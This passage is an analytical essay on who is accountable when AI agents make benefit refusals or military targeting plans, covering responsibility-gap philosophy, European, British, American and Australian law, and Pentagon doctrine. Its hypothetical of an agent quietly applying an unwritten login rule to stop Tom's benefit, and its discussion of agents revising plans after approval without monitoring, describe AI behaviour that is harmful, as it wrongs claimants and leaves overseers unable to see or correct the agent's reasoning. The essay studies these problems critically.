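Philosophers raised this problem long before ministries could buy AI agents. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. A machine that keeps learning after delivery may follow rules that its makers did not write and its operators cannot foresee. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

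In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. The programmers may not be to blame if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and the commander who sent it did not pick the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that an army can fight justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes, so he thought using such weapons would be wrong.

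Critics reply that designers, buyers and commanders remain responsible for their own choices. A ministry that uses an agent despite knowing it cannot predict the agent's mistakes has still made a choice. The law often makes people pay for harm they did not foresee in detail, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that whether there is a responsibility gap depends on the responsibilities people agree to assign, not on how complicated the technology is.

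This reply works well for compensation, which only needs a rule about who pays, but less well for blame. If a ministry tested an agent properly and watched it closely, and the agent still made a bad mistake, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. The same is true when a careful official makes an honest mistake. If the mistake is a refused benefit, most people could probably accept that nobody is to blame, as long as the state put it right. Sparrow's argument is harder to answer because it concerns deaths, which money can't put right.

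Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447, and observed that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over the automated system. She compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, but one that protects the technology and its makers rather than the driver. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had reportedly been streaming a television programme, so the charge had some basis, but Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

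An official who has one minute per case and whose name is on the refusal would be in much the same position as that driver. With fewer layers of managers, it might at least be harder to pass the blame down to that official, but whoever is left at the top would know even less about each case.

### European rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A ministry would normally rely on the last exception.

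A decision can fall under Article 22 even if an official signs it. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation could be an automated decision if officials almost always accept it. In 2025 the court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. An agency that doesn't know why its agent refused a claim would struggle to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 but keeping the exception for decisions that national law authorises.

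Germany uses that exception cautiously. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated administrative acts only where a legal provision permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Under this rule, software could set a fixed fee but not decide whether someone is reliable enough to hold a licence. The section covers only full automation, so an official may still sign a decision that an AI agent recommends.

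The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess who is entitled to essential benefits. Suppliers must design such a system to keep records and allow human oversight, and authorities must assign competent staff to oversee it. People affected by a decision can ask what part the system played in it. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so for now claimants have to rely on data protection and administrative law.

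Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes to automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may let software make most significant decisions alone. They must tell the person affected and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so a purely formal signature should not count as involvement. The change matters less for benefits than for banks or employers, because the Social Security Act 1998 already authorised benefit decisions by computer.

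### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process of law. The Supreme Court treated existing welfare benefits as a form of property in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), so an agency generally has to give notice and a chance to respond. How much more it must do depends on what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much an extra safeguard would help and what that safeguard would cost.

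In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argued that automation undermines procedural protections because it blurs the line between making a rule and applying it. Agencies normally consult the public before they make a rule and give the affected person a hearing before they apply it. A programmer who translates a policy into code can change the rule without either step. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits software. Citron recommended that systems record the rules behind each decision and that hearing officers explain in detail how much they had relied on the computer.

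Cary Coglianese and David Lehr (2017) were more optimistic in *Regulating by Robot*. They argued that agencies could use machine learning responsibly within existing American law. On due process, they said an accurate algorithm might reduce the risk of mistakes more than another hearing would. They also thought an agency could usually delegate power it received from Congress to a machine, because people still choose the algorithm's goal and the algorithm works rather like a measuring instrument.

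That comparison fits an algorithm whose goal is a mathematical formula, but it fits less well when an agency tells an AI agent in ordinary English to decide who had a good reason for missing an appointment. The AI must then decide what counts as a good reason. Claimants also can't work out what to dispute from a low average error rate. In a 2025 memorandum, the White House asked federal agencies to provide human oversight and a route of appeal for high-impact AI, but a memorandum is much easier to withdraw than a statute.

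American courts have at least shown that a state can be made to pay for automated decisions. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court held that people the state had accused of fraud using its MiDAS software could seek damages from it for due process violations. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement, about seven years after it began correcting the system.

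### Australia after Robodebt

Robodebt gave Australia an unusually strong reason to reform, but by late 2026 the country still had no general law on automated decisions. The royal commission on Robodebt had recommended a consistent legal framework and a body to monitor and audit the systems. The Attorney-General's Department counted 46 Acts that authorise automated decisions, some with detailed safeguards and others with none. It consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

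Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* on 7 September. It would make safeguards compulsory across the federal government. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* lists transparency, human oversight and rights of review among them. According to a news report on Chaney's website, the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was preparing its own safeguards.

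For now, Australian practice relies on naming a responsible person. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who prepare bills, explains that software needs express authority from Parliament to make a decision under legislation. The bill must also name someone with ultimate responsibility, usually the minister or the head of the department. The law then treats that person as having made every decision the system makes. This gives a court somebody to hold to account, but a department head who has legally made a million decisions can't explain each of them.

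Under the guidance, officials should take legal advice before they automate discretion or judgement, and should expect Senate committees to examine such proposals. This guidance is weaker than the German prohibition. Barlow reports in *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns* that a bill on the national disability insurance scheme would let software exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements.

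Automated decisions in Australia may also be hard to change. Kate Chaney MP's *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) claims that new tools in aged care and disability support leave people little ability to override them. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) claims that a reviewer, even at the Administrative Review Tribunal, can only order a new assessment by the same system. If so, a claimant could win every review and keep getting the same decision.

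### A refusal under a rule no official wrote

Suppose Tom, who receives a sickness benefit, misses a medical examination because the appointment letter arrived late. The benefits office has told an AI agent to decide whether claimants had good cause, in line with past decisions. The agent has read thousands of old files and found that officials usually refused people who had recently logged in to their online accounts. Tom had logged in to change his bank details. The letter came only by post, so the login doesn't show that he knew about the appointment, but the agent counts it against him and stops his benefit. The notice tells him that he did not show good cause.

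No official wrote the login rule, and perhaps nobody at the office knows that it exists.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent decide alone? | Yes, under the Social Security Act 1998 | Probably not, because the authority has discretion |
| Who gives the reasons? | The department, in a written statement if Tom asks for one | The benefits authority, in the notice or later on request |
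| Who can reverse the refusal? | An official, then the First-tier Tribunal, which can decide for itself whether Tom had good cause | An official, then a social court, which can cancel the refusal but normally leaves discretion to the authority |
| Who pays? | The department pays the arrears, and may add a discretionary payment for maladministration | The authority pays the arrears, in some cases with interest, and the state may owe damages if someone acting for it was at fault |

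The German answer to the first question comes from section 31a of the procedural code for social benefits, which applies here instead of section 35a. Section 31a allows full automation unless something about the case calls for an official. It also requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss, such as Tom's late letter. If someone misses an examination, the authority "may" refuse a benefit after a written warning. Lawyers generally take this discretion as a reason to involve an official.

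The reasons given for a decision are the weak point in both countries. An official can truthfully write that Tom missed the examination and that the evidence did not show good cause, without knowing about the login rule. To find that rule, the office would have to rerun Tom's file without the login record and see whether the agent then accepted his excuse. But somebody would first have to suspect that the login record mattered, and it is one entry among perhaps hundreds.

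The British tribunal can help Tom without knowing how the agent reached its decision, because it hears his account of the late letter and makes its own decision. But the login rule stays in force for everyone who does not appeal. Robodebt similarly continued after tribunal defeats. If a German court cancelled the refusal because no official had exercised discretion, it would identify a fault in every refusal the agent had issued in the same way. Tom might then have to wait for the authority to decide his case again.

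Taxpayers bear the cost in both countries. The official responsible for the British computer would not normally pay Tom anything, and the supplier would reimburse the department only if the contract required it. In Germany, the state owes damages only if someone acting for it breached a duty intentionally or negligently. Since no official decided Tom's case, he would have to show that the people who chose, tested or supervised the agent were careless. If they were not, he would get his arrears but no damages for other losses, such as the flat he lost in the meantime. Matthias's gap has a practical effect here, and a legislature could close it by making the state liable for its agents' mistakes without proof of fault.

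### Commanders and agents that plan

Under the long-standing doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law, a commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes only if the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

The doctrine of command responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and an AI agent cannot form criminal intent. If an agent wrongly labels a hospital as a command post and an officer approves the strike in good faith, there may be no crime for which the commander could be responsible. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander's own conduct was criminal, for example because the commander knew that the agent often mislabelled hospitals and used it anyway.

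American doctrine also makes commanders answerable to their superiors for everything their units do. This wider duty covers an AI agent's mistakes, and a superior can relieve a commander without proving a crime. But the superiors judging the commander belong to the same chain of command that bought the agent and set the pace of targeting.

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that this standard has no agreed definition. American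 diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation.

The Pentagon's directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention, while a semi-autonomous one can attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An agent that plans does neither. It might reduce 1,000 possible targets to three and recommend a missile for each, leaving an officer to pick one. Formally, the officer selected the target, but the agent had already ruled out the other 997. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents fall under the directive's definitions.

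Responsibility can also be hard to assign when the situation changes after approval. In Just Security's example, a commander approves a drone attack on a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks and break the laws of war, it is unclear how far the commander is responsible. This question would arise constantly with the Adaptive Staff that Jensen and Strohmeyer favour, because its agents keep revising a plan after the commander has chosen it.

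In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed in September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new text. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so an AI agent cannot be part of it. It also says that commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible and accountable, but that passage concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and does not say who answers for a bad plan. An introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz notes that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command and not with outside regulators.

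The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The document calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but provides none. A Pentagon official said that commanders remain in charge of every decision. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive, said that he was not very worried about an update, but that Congress had an opportunity to protect human judgement by law.

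Congress can also send auditors. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. The Pentagon has had six principles for responsible AI since 2021, but KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO's Alissa Czyz described them as a memo rather than an instruction. Officials on four of the ten projects said their requirements did not align with the principles. The division that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

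Officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so these answers may improve. Without monitoring, a commander who has to explain a bad strike may have no record of what the agent recommended, what it left out or when it changed the plan.
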